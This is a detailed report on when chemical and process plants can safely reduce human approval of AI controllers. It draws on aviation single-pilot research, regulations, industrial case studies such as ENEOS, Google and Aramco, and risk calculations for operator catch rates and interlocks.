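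Because people are groggy just after waking (sleep inertia), the procedure barred the returning captain from touching anything or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots said a fixed wait felt artificial, especially for the person legally responsible for the flight.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted the aircraft without waiting for the captain to be ready. The crew later changed the airport in four of those eight. One lone pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed. Waiting also had a drawback in the hydraulic scenario, where another pilot kept flying towards Iceland until his captain could take part, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible and while the other suitable airports were getting farther away.

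The second pilot also catches small slips. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because the disconnection set off another warning.

The hydraulic fault set off a type of warning that the checklist listed as a reason to recall the captain, and most pilots called at once. The illness scenario had no such trigger, and calls came between about 12 and 38 minutes after its reference point, although a simulator problem had shortened the timetable for one crew. A plant that tells supervisors to step in "if the controller behaves abnormally" should expect a similar spread in response times. A rule such as "take over if feed exceeds product by 10 percent for five minutes" would leave less to judgement.

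This experiment can reveal problems but measures them poorly, as Rutten and colleagues acknowledge. With eight solo decisions, the 95 percent interval for the share that crews would later change runs from 16 to 84 percent, and a changed decision isn't necessarily dangerous. No crew flew the same scenarios with two pilots at the controls throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes a full crew would have avoided. In one case, a captain who had already returned also chose Lisbon without noticing the closure.

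The captains waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar rather than sleeping, and the aircraft diagnosed the hydraulic faults and displayed the steps to take. Some crews thought a less clear-cut failure would have been harder. The level transmitter at Texas City failed in the way the final report describes as hardest to detect, with no warning and a wrong but plausible reading.

#### Waking up to an engine fire

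In the second experiment, the resting pilots did sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6*, had pilots arrive at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. For three crews, an unexpected airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. Two other crews had the planned two and a half hours of rest and faced the same fire 40 minutes after it ended.

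The crews with a newly woken pilot were no slower to deal with the fire, but this is almost no evidence of equal safety because the study compared only three such crews with two others. The researchers had planned to test ten crews both ways but couldn't recruit them. One of the three woken pilots didn't consider himself fit to act, so the captain finished alone, with more effort.

The pilots who were meant to stay awake may be the bigger concern. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported boredom. These reports are consistent with Bainbridge's argument about monitoring a system that rarely needs intervention.

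#### Why the answer was no

Three gaps contributed most to the result. The first was the difficulty of detecting that the only pilot awake had become ill or fallen asleep. In an older study cited by Rutten and colleagues, a second pilot in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a second pilot. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as the second pilot took to notice.

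Plants have this problem too, and moving to human-on-the-loop control makes it worse. In advisory mode, people can notice that an operator has fallen asleep because the operator stops approving moves. In closed loop, no approvals are needed, so a sleeping operator looks the same as a satisfied one. Trains use a device that the driver must respond to at intervals, and the researchers suggest something similar for the cockpit, but warn that it must not distract the pilot or raise false alarms. If an operator can respond to such a device without thinking, the response shows only that the operator is awake.

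The second gap was cross-checking. Two pilots check each other's settings and decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that replaces this for every task. A plant that removes approvals loses a similar cross-check, although there a person was checking a machine rather than another person.

The third was sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes. Some emergencies allow far less time to respond. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

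Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown flying with one pilot to be as safe as flying with two, which is different from finding it unsafe. Part of the reason is that manufacturers didn't give them details of the new systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, and they say repeatedly that they therefore couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. The regulator treated the missing evidence as a reason to refuse, and a plant manager can do the same when a supplier won't disclose how a controller detects a bad sensor.

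European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes during a flight, followed by a 20-minute recovery period and a briefing. The manufacturers proposed a solo period of 150 minutes including recovery, a large extension of what pilots already do. Experience with short naps can't show whether the longer period is safe, because the pilot left awake probably gets more tired and bored with time.

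#### What has happened since

EASA's rulemaking now focuses on new cockpit technology for ordinary two-pilot flights. Systems that monitor pilots' alertness or reduce their workload will have to be shown to help on these flights, with data from normal operations, before the agency considers using them to replace a pilot. As with the clear-weather landings, the evidence is collected while the pilots who might be replaced are still in the cockpit.

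Before the study came out, EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Flying with one pilot for the whole journey is further off, and the project produced only a *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* on it (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025).

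### A permission withdrawn

For years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. In September 2026 it announced that it would stop granting these exemptions and cancel existing ones, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026).

The FAA gave two reasons. First, over 18 years, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar but mostly lighter Citations when both were flown by a single pilot. Second, many of the organisations that trained pilots under the exemptions had broken the conditions. The FAA found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions didn't allow, and falsified checks. It had already cancelled or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 out of 14 holders in one group.

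The accident figures compare single-pilot flights in jets certified for two pilots with single-pilot flights in jets certified to a different standard. They don't show how the first group would have done with a second pilot, so they can't be used to measure the second pilot's value. The broken conditions are more useful to a plant. If a company approves closed-loop operation on condition that operators do monthly drills, the approval is justified only to the extent that records show the drills were done.

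### What the rules for AI require of the human

Rules written specifically for AI, by contrast, specify what role people should have and mostly leave it to the company to decide what evidence is enough.

#### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how the machine and its user divide the work. The plant equivalents in the last column are approximate, and the agency's rules don't apply to plants.

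| Level | What the AI does | Nearest arrangement in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software that filters sensor readings |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Advisory mode |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Closed loop with a supervisor |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | An unattended unit |

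Moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control is roughly the step from Level 1 to Level 2. In 2026 the agency released for comment a draft extending its technical guidance to Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent altogether. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, the technique behind the ENEOS controller.

This guidance is not yet binding law. The agency published its first proposed rules on AI in late 2025, and in September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described it as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. Companies can use the levels to state what they are asking for. The levels describe a role, so a system doesn't qualify for Level 2 by reaching a particular failure rate.

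#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot signs that it is going wrong, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

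Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A closed-loop controller with an attentive supervisor and a working stop function could comply. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article doesn't quantify any of these.

A stop button is also a limited safeguard in a plant, because stopping the controller does not by itself put the process in a safe state. The column is still full of hot liquid, and somebody or something has to run it. A plant would therefore need to specify whether ordinary control loops, manual operation or an automatic shutdown takes over.

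The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness alone probably won't do much to prevent the bias, since most of the Berlin students who had received only a warning about their diagnostic aid still missed its first failure.

Many process controllers may fall outside Article 14. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not refineries or chemical works. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of equipment that EU product law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. This may include some machinery and pressure equipment. A controller that only optimises setpoints, with separate interlocks, could well fall into neither category.

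The act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current consolidated text for its own kind of system before relying on any of these dates.

#### Japan's guidelines for plants

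The guidance most specific to the subject comes from Japan, where three government bodies, responsible for industry, labour and fire safety, issued *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in 2020 and revised them in 2021. Under the guidelines, a company should work backwards through three kinds of quality, starting with what the whole system must achieve in use, such as avoiding a dangerous temperature. It then sets requirements for the AI component's output, and finally for how engineers build the component, including that the training data cover the conditions that matter.

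The guidelines draw on a Japanese quality standard for machine learning that sets a safety level for the AI component. The required level rises with the severity of the possible harm and falls if people can be expected to avoid that harm. This comes close to a rule for trading human review for machine reliability. If a company has set a low level because an operator checks every recommendation, it should reassess that level when the checks stop. The guidelines don't specify how many hours of good performance would justify ending the checks.

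#### American and allied guidance

The December 2025 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners is the most cautious of the four about closed-loop control, which it advises owners to limit. It also expresses doubt about using large language models for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and it too sets no threshold at which an owner could relax the advice.

None of the four gives a numerical test for reducing review. The nearest number a plant has is the IEC 61511 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which predates learned controllers. Meeting that limit wouldn't justify running a controller without approvals, because the standard doesn't cover whether operators would still catch the failures that remain.

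Regulators can reasonably defend not setting a maximum failure rate, because a single limit would be wrong for most plants. The acceptable rate for a controller on a water tank should differ by orders of magnitude from the rate for one on a reactor that can run away. But without a limit, a company can satisfy the rules by describing its oversight without measuring whether it works.

### What the approved systems had in common

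The three approved systems share several features that an AI process controller often lacks.

| | Automatic landing | F-16 pull-up | NuScale crew | Typical AI process controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One approach and landing | One recovery manoeuvre | Running reactors of a single design | Choosing many settings, all day |
| If something fails | Climb away, or finish on the remaining parts | The pilot is still flying | Reactors shut down and cool themselves | Depends on the unit |
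| Measure of success | Where the wheels touch, and how often they may miss | No pull-up before an alert pilot would act | Required tasks done in time | Often production or energy use |
| Copies | Same design across a fleet | Same design across a fleet | Same design for each reactor | Usually trained separately for each plant |
| Who judged the evidence | FAA | US Air Force | NRC | Often the company that wants the change |

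The second row probably matters most. In all three cases, the designers had a way to handle a failure that didn't depend on an idle person stepping in quickly and skilfully. The proposal for one pilot during cruise only partly met this condition, because the backup was sometimes only a sleeping colleague, who would be slow to respond. A plant can often meet it with independent interlocks if the unit has a safe state. If a reactor's reaction continues after the feed stops, the plant may have to create that safe state, for example by adding automatic emergency cooling.

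Other features are easier to provide. A company can freeze the controller's model so that all the evidence applies to one fixed system, as with an autopilot. Before the trial begins, it can also choose a safety measure as the measure of success, such as how often the process crosses a fixed limit. An assessor from outside the project could do part of a regulator's job, given access to the supplier's data and the authority to refuse approval. Not all of these cases had outside approval, since the US Air Force was judging a system for its own aircraft, but its own pilots bore the risk of a bad decision.

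Plants would find the narrow task and the large fleet harder to imitate. Autopilots perform the same landing thousands of times a day around the world, which gives engineers a larger record than any single column can provide. A plant can narrow the task by letting the controller run alone only in steady conditions, with tight limits on each setting, and requiring approval again during start-up or a change of feed. This also makes it easier to test whether the controller can run safely alone, since its past hours in those conditions are evidence of how it would perform.

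The study of solo flying also had a baseline that many plants would lack, a description of how safely people do the job now. It recorded how two pilots handle each event before examining what one could do. A plant that has never measured how many bad moves its operators catch when approving each move can't show that closed-loop operation would be equally safe, even if it were.

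## How plants have handed over control in stages

Several companies already let AI controllers run process units without anyone approving each move. Most of the evidence comes from those companies and their suppliers, who have published much more about energy savings than about what their operators did. The order in which the companies handed over control is still worth copying, as long as a plant also measures what its operators do.

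### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials controller with the 840-hour record runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Before the AI took over, operators adjusted two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat from other processes as they could, because steam had to make up any shortfall. The supply of waste heat varied, and rain or snow could quickly disturb the column. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its DCS and with advanced process control, the family of methods that includes MPC.

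According to Yokogawa (2022), the project began in August 2020, when the chemical company JSR still owned the plant. This controller sends valve positions through the DCS instead of picking setpoints for ordinary loops, so no loop beneath it can correct a bad value.

Engineers first built a simulator of the column, and the algorithm learned the task on it in about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Earlier research also relied on simulation. For example, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant.

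The engineers then used past data to check what the controller would have done, including when the column was in trouble. They also ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global reports that the team sent the model back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or weren't sure it would save energy.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500. The companies' accounts don't include how many recommendations the operators rejected or how many bad ones they accepted. Those two figures would have been the best evidence of whether the approvals were still useful.

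Closed-loop operation began on 17 January 2022. Rule-based limits restricted the AI's moves, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off. The team had defined success beforehand as at least 30 days under AI control. The run ended after 35 days because the plant shut down for planned maintenance, so the team can't have chosen a flattering moment to stop. But a target for how often the level left its normal range would have been more informative than a target for duration.

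Nobody took over during the 35 days, but some operators wanted to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls are a good sign that operators were watching, but they also show that the count of zero takeovers depends partly on whether operators felt free to stop the controller. If they had stopped it before phoning, the plant would have counted several takeovers with the same controller. A plant should let operators stop the AI without asking, and it should log the times they considered stopping it.

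Staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI, and one says it is 100 percent reliable. That confidence is understandable after years without a known model failure, but people in the laboratory experiments checked automation least when it had behaved consistently.

The test resumed after the maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller after almost a year of use. According to the announcement, the controller used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. The figure doesn't cover the whole plant's steam use, and the companies don't describe any adjustment for weather or production rate.

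Their accounts conflict on whether the same model was used throughout. In the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the shutdown. In Yokogawa's later account, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, and staff are still refining it. If the later account is right, the 840 hours and the four years of routine use belong to different versions and can't be added together as evidence for one controller.

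If the AI fails, the plant returns to what staff call normal DCS operation, which for these two valves means operators adjust them by hand, because every attempt at conventional automation had failed. The backup therefore depends on the kind of skill that Bainbridge expected to fade. Operators used to adjust the valves about 35,000 times a year, and the companies don't mention whether they still practise.

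### Refineries, gas plants and cooling systems

ENEOS worked with the AI company Preferred Networks on a system for its Kawasaki refinery that learned from past operating data, supplemented by simulation. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes a two-day run on a butadiene extraction unit, in which the AI monitored 25 factors and adjusted 12 valves. The run was a demonstration rather than a reliability test, because two days without a failure rule out only failure rates above one every 16 hours, by the rule of three.

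After more trials, the companies began continuous operation in January 2023, using 363 sensors (ENEOS, 2023). A much larger crude distillation unit followed in January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). It has 24 factors to control and 930 sensors (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The company says both units run more economically and stably than under manual operation, but these accounts give no percentages or intervention counts.

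Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia uses several AI agents from Yokogawa to control the process that uses amine, a solvent, to remove acid gases from natural gas. The companies extended AI control section by section, in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power. It also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but gives no figure. Yokogawa published these first results while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

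The petrochemical company Borouge and Honeywell have run a trial on a live plant at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* cites results that "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower operating costs. These figures are estimates, not measured savings.

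Honeywell's system is meant to detect abnormal situations and deal with them for the operator. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the company expects this to let each operator look after more of the plant and less experienced operators perform like veterans. This is riskier than the arrangement at Yokkaichi, where the AI took over a routine adjustment. Abnormal situations provide the least data for testing a controller, and operators who rarely handle them will be less prepared for the ones the AI can't manage.

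Honeywell also sells an assistant that only advises. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes before the alarms would have sounded, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). In the earlier compressor example, the operator finished three minutes too late, so even five extra minutes would have been enough. The benefit also depends on how many predictions are false, which Honeywell's figure doesn't cover.

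Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, still uses its models in advisory mode at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations to recommend operating conditions, which operators review before making changes. Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that daily steam use in one distillation process had fallen by an average of 6 percent since operators began receiving the recommendations in late 2024. The company is now developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems. Because it already gets the 6 percent saving with operators deciding, it should justify automatic transfer only by the additional saving.

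Google's data centres have gone further, moving from AI recommendations to direct AI control. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 percent in cooling energy when managers decided whether to follow the AI's recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators then asked for automatic control because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Savings were 12 percent when direct control started and about 30 percent nine months later. The 40 percent may have been measured against a different baseline, but Google had also deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

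The most careful comparison comes from a related project in commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month tests of an AI controller at each of two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the conventional automatic controller ran the cooling on alternate days, so both had similar weather and demand. The analysis excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The paper gives details on operating limits for one of the tests, in which the AI stayed within them about as often as the conventional controller.

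Under this design, the sites also practised returning to conventional control every other day. But the design compared two automatic controllers, so it can't show how much human review contributed. The researchers also retrained the model daily, so no version ran for long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

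Luo and colleagues do give a reason to keep monitoring the AI. Their software caught many missing or implausible readings, but they found other data problems only by watching the AI closely or by noticing that the building's control system had removed it from control.

| Project | Who acts | What the companies reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | AI | Takeovers in 35 days, product quality, steam | Recommendations that operators rejected |
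| ENEOS, Kawasaki | AI | Number of sensors, better economy | Size of the gain, interventions |
| Aramco, Fadhili | AI | Amine, steam and power | Size of the fall in interventions |
| Borouge, Ruwais | AI, in a trial | Potential gains | Measured gains |
| Evonik Oxeno | Operators | Steam | How often operators disagreed |
| Google data centres | AI | Cooling energy | How often operators or safeguards ended AI control |
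| Commercial buildings | AI on alternate days | Energy, time within limits | What staff contributed |

None of these accounts gives figures for how many controller errors people missed, how quickly they took over or how closely they watched. The projects are good evidence that AI controllers can save energy and run for long periods, but very weak evidence that operators can safely pay less attention.

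### Five stages and the evidence for each

A plant can combine the steps these companies took into five stages. Before moving to the next stage, it should collect the evidence that will be harder to get afterwards.

| Stage | Who moves the valve | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody, because the plant is simulated | The controller copes with false readings, stuck valves and start-ups, on a simulator that engineers have checked against the plant |
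| Shadow running | The operator, who doesn't see the AI's choice | Engineers have explained the large disagreements and replayed the risky ones |
| Advisory mode | The operator, who sees the AI's choice first | Counts of bad recommendations caught and missed, in all the conditions the AI will handle |
| Bounded closed loop | The AI, with the operator watching as closely as before | Few breaches of process limits, and successful tests of takeover and fallback |
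| Reduced watching | The AI, while the operator does other work | Continued checks, because there is no further stage |

#### Simulation

An accurate prediction model can still be useless for control. Luo and colleagues found that their early models often ignored the AI's possible actions and predicted from the state of the building alone. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout the data, so the models could predict well without learning what those settings did.

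The team found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers knew. For example, running two chillers when little cooling is needed should use more energy than running one. A plant could similarly check whether its column model predicts roughly the right increase in vapour when the furnace fires harder.

#### Shadow running

During shadow running, engineers can check whether the controller recognises unfamiliar conditions. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency has published design examples for AI in plants, including the Kawasaki system. The agency lists requirements that the system report when the plant is outside the range it has learned, and that it rarely mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. Engineers can test this by seeing whether the warning appears during start-ups and unusual feeds. If the controller gives no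 warning during a start-up it wasn't trained on, it isn't ready to advise operators.

Operators shouldn't see the AI's choices at this stage. If they do, they may start to copy them, and agreement between operator and AI will then be weaker evidence that the AI's choices are sound.

#### Advisory mode

Advisory mode is the last stage at which an operator records a judgement on every move, so the plant should use it to build the intervention log and estimate the catch rate. The plant should also have operators supervise the controller in a training simulator with planted errors, to estimate how much the catch rate would fall if operators no longer approved each move.

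The length of this stage should depend on which conditions it has covered. ENEOS's six months of operator entry covered only part of a year's weather. A plant could stop using advisory mode during steady running after six months but keep using it for start-ups until it has been through enough of them.

#### Bounded closed loop

At first, the AI might control one unit, in steady conditions, on day shifts when engineers are on site. The plant can then extend the AI's control one step at a time, as Aramco did with sections of its gas plant. If a plant adds a unit, relaxes the limits and installs a retrained model in the same week, nobody will know which change caused the next upset.

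The operator's duties shouldn't shrink yet. If operators get a second unit on the day closed-loop operation begins, the plant can't separate the effect of the extra work from the effect of no longer approving the controller's actions. Before the next stage, the plant should test whether operators notice when the controller goes wrong without warning. Most of these tests should be run in a simulator, because deliberately causing a dangerous error on a live column would be reckless.

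#### Reduced watching

Letting the AI act and letting the operator stop monitoring are separate decisions, although it is easy to make both at once. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the inventors of Yokogawa's algorithm, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff still have to monitor the process from the control room, as they do with ordinary controllers. The Japanese document on the Kawasaki system describes a future plant that runs with fewer people, with some staff moved to finding equipment faults.

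Before taking that step, a plant needs to show through tests that operators notice deliberately introduced faults while doing their new work, and that the smallest crew on the roster can handle a site-wide upset. The accounts of the projects above describe no such tests.

### Limits on what the controller may do

An action limit restricts the controller's moves regardless of what its model has learned. Suppose a column's bottom valve is normally 45 percent open. The plant might let the controller set it between 35 and 60 percent, and change it by at most two percentage points every 15 minutes. A controller that wrongly kept opening the valve would need eight moves, or nearly two hours, to reach 60 percent. The rate limit gives the operator time to notice, and the range limit stops small errors from adding up indefinitely.

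Engineers still have to check that the range itself is safe. They can simulate the column with the valves held at every combination of their range limits and see whether any combination leads to a hazard before an operator could take over. They need to test the valves together because opening the feed valve and closing the bottom valve may each be harmless alone but overfill the column when combined.

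Google's AI discards low-confidence actions and those that break the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. This second check works even if the cloud software is faulty, but both checks could pass a bad action if they use the same false reading.

Limits can also be too tight. The AI that Luo and colleagues tested had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting state of the cooling system. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. The team also relaxed constraints that kept the AI from doing useful things the conventional controller did. Writing down every limit was hard because the building managers had never needed to do it. A plant can expect the same difficulty, since an experienced operator may follow many unwritten limits.

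#### Checking the forecast instead of the move

A fixed limit ignores the current state of the process. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a check that accounts for it. A language model proposed new product targets for a simulated column every five minutes. The check copied the column's current state into a second simulation, ran it 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets and compared the result with nine limits. If the forecast broke a limit, the software blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets.

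In six out of ten runs, the language model stopped controlling to the product specification. At one operating point, the check cut the worst accumulated error in product quality from about 11.5 to 0.8, in the paper's units, but did not bring the column back to specification. A one-line change to the model's instructions removed the behaviour. If a plant's limits keep blocking the controller, the plant should fix the controller, even if the limits are working.

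Many of the blocks had little to do with bad decisions. Across 250 runs, the check intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the required product purity lay exactly on a safety limit. This left no margin, so tiny deviations during normal operation could trigger a block. Operators who saw those blocks as warnings would soon learn to ignore them. The plant should set its normal target and the safety limit together, with a gap between them.

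The check also missed the early stages of slow failures. Each proposal in a series can look safe for the next 30 minutes while the series as a whole moves the column towards failure, and the software intervenes only near the end. A longer forecast would catch some of these failures sooner but would depend more on the accuracy of the simulation.

Rosenthal's comparison with MPC also helps to decide what the AI should control. The language model was much better than MPC at moving the column to new targets far from its usual conditions, but it accumulated about ten times as much error when holding the column steady against disturbances. These results come from one simulated column and mainly one language model, so the numbers won't carry over to other plants. The results still support the choice at Yokkaichi, where the team used AI only on a task that ordinary control had failed to automate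 and left the working loops alone.

### Falling back to conventional control

A fallback is whatever runs the process when the AI stops. Google's fallback is a set of conventional rules, and the system switches to a neutral state automatically if the AI breaks a safety constraint. Operators can also end AI control at any time. At Yokkaichi, the fallback for the two valves is a person, so its speed depends on how quickly that person can take over.

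Keeping the last accepted setting, as in Rosenthal's simulation, is the simplest fallback, but it is not always safe. A valve position that suited the column an hour ago may overfill it after the feed rate rises. Holding the setting is reasonable for a few minutes while another controller or a person takes over.

Switching from the AI to the conventional controller can disturb the process. If the AI has opened a valve to 58 percent and the conventional controller starts from its last value of 45 percent, the valve jumps. Engineers prevent this by making the conventional controller track the valve's actual position while it is inactive, so that it starts from 58 percent and moves the valve gradually. Google also smooths its transfers of control.

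Even if the switch to the conventional controller starts smoothly, that controller may not cope with the state in which the AI left the process. AI controllers save energy partly by running equipment in unusual ways. Google's operators were surprised when theirs made colder water than normal in winter, and operators at Yokkaichi saw valve moves they would never have thought of. A plant should therefore test the switch both in routine conditions and when the AI is furthest from normal practice. If the conventional controller works only near the old settings, the AI's action limits should keep the process near them.

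An interlock is the last resort when the AI, the operator and the fallback have all failed. The summary of Japan's guidelines published by FDMA describes it as a system that ensures safety separately from the AI's input, processing and output. To keep its input separate, the interlock needs its own transmitter.

### Adding up the risk

With estimates of controller errors, missed errors and operator slips, a plant can compare its total risk before and after the change. The earlier total-risk formula included only hazards that nothing but the operator could stop. With an interlock that fails with probability q, and counting accidents instead of harm, it becomes

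*accidents per year = [F × (1 − p) + H] × q*

F is now the number of dangerous controller errors a year, H is the number of operator slips a year, and p is still the operators' catch rate. The figures below are invented. They assume that F is 12 and that the interlock fails one time in 100.

| | Errors missed | Operator slips a year | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 30% | 4 | (12 × 0.3 + 4) × 0.01 = 0.076 |
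| On the loop, fairly watchful | 60% | 0 | 12 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.072 |
| On the loop, barely watching | 90% | 0 | 12 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108 |

Even if operators miss twice as many errors as before, the plant is slightly safer because they no longer make slips of their own. If they miss three times as many, accidents rise by 42 percent.

If the change eliminates slips, the two arrangements are equally safe when the share of missed errors rises by H/F. In this example, that is 4/12, or 33 percentage points, so supervising operators can miss up to about 63 percent of errors before the change makes the plant less safe. The interlock's failure probability cancels out, so a better interlock makes both arrangements safer but doesn't change which one is safer.

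Assuming no slips is optimistic, since supervisors still enter targets and sometimes take over. With one slip a year, the fairly watchful crew would have 0.082 accidents a year, more than before the change. The 0.004 advantage in the table is far too small to rely on when p may be uncertain by tens of percentage points.

Action limits can change the comparison more than extra vigilance, because a plant depends less on operators noticing dangerous errors when its controller can make fewer of them. If the limits prevent half of these errors, F falls from 12 to 6. In-the-loop operation then has 0.058 accidents a year, and on-the-loop operation has 0.054 even if operators miss 90 percent of the errors.

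All of these risks would be unacceptable on a real column with a serious explosion hazard, since 0.076 a year means an accident about every 13 years. The plant would need further protection whichever arrangement it used. These totals are only rough, because the interlock would have to act between 7 and 11 times a year, well into HSE's high-demand range.

#### When the controller and the interlock share a sensor

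The calculation so far assumes that the interlock and controller fail independently. Now suppose both read the same level transmitter, and that once in ten years its reading sticks at a normal value while the column fills. The controller makes a dangerous error and the interlock doesn't act, so only the operator can prevent the accident. This causes only one in 120 controller errors, and the total number of errors stays the same.

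| Accidents a year | In the loop | On the loop, 60% missed | On the loop, 90% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared sensor fault | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.108 |
| One every ten years | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.197 |
| One every ten years, and operators always miss it | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| One every 100 years | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.117 |

One such fault every ten years changes the on-the-loop arrangement from slightly safer to about a quarter more dangerous, even with fairly watchful operators. The operators are the only protection against that fault, so their catch rate matters much more.

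The third row may be more realistic. If the control-room screen shows the same false level, operators may miss the fault in either arrangement, as the Texas City crew did. In that case, keeping approvals would add the risk of slips without protecting against the sensor fault.

Giving the interlock its own transmitter removes most of the risk from a shared fault, but the two transmitters can still fail together. If they are the same model and the same technician calibrates them, one mistake or sticky deposit could affect both. The last row assumes this happens in one out of ten sensor faults, or once in 100 years. The totals for the first two arrangements are then nearly equal again, so the decision depends on how many errors the plant's own operators would miss.

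## Checking after the change, and when to reverse it

Once an AI controller runs in closed loop, operators no longer have to accept or reject its recommendations, so the plant can't count rejections. Operators may become less watchful over the following months without any obvious sign in the records. The plant needs other ways to detect this, and a practical way to restore approvals if it happens.

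### Signs in the plant's records

Some signs come from the operators and some from the controller, and each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators respond to alarms later | They are watching less | They were busy with something more urgent |
| They acknowledge alarms without acting | They silence alarms by habit | The alarm needs no action and shouldn't exist |
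| They stop opening the column's screens | Nobody is checking the controller | An overview screen shows the same values |
| Nobody has run the unit by hand for months | Skills are fading | Operators practise in a simulator |
| The controller's moves often sit at their limits | The process or a sensor has changed | The limits are too tight |
| Inputs fall outside the training range | The controller's past record no longer applies | The new conditions are harmless |

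Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether signs of the first three kinds can predict how well operators handle an alarm. They used logs from 92 people on the simulated formaldehyde plant, including reaction times, alarms silenced or acknowledged, and the number of screens and procedures opened. Some of these measures predicted the outcome, which is useful because a plant can collect them without eye trackers.

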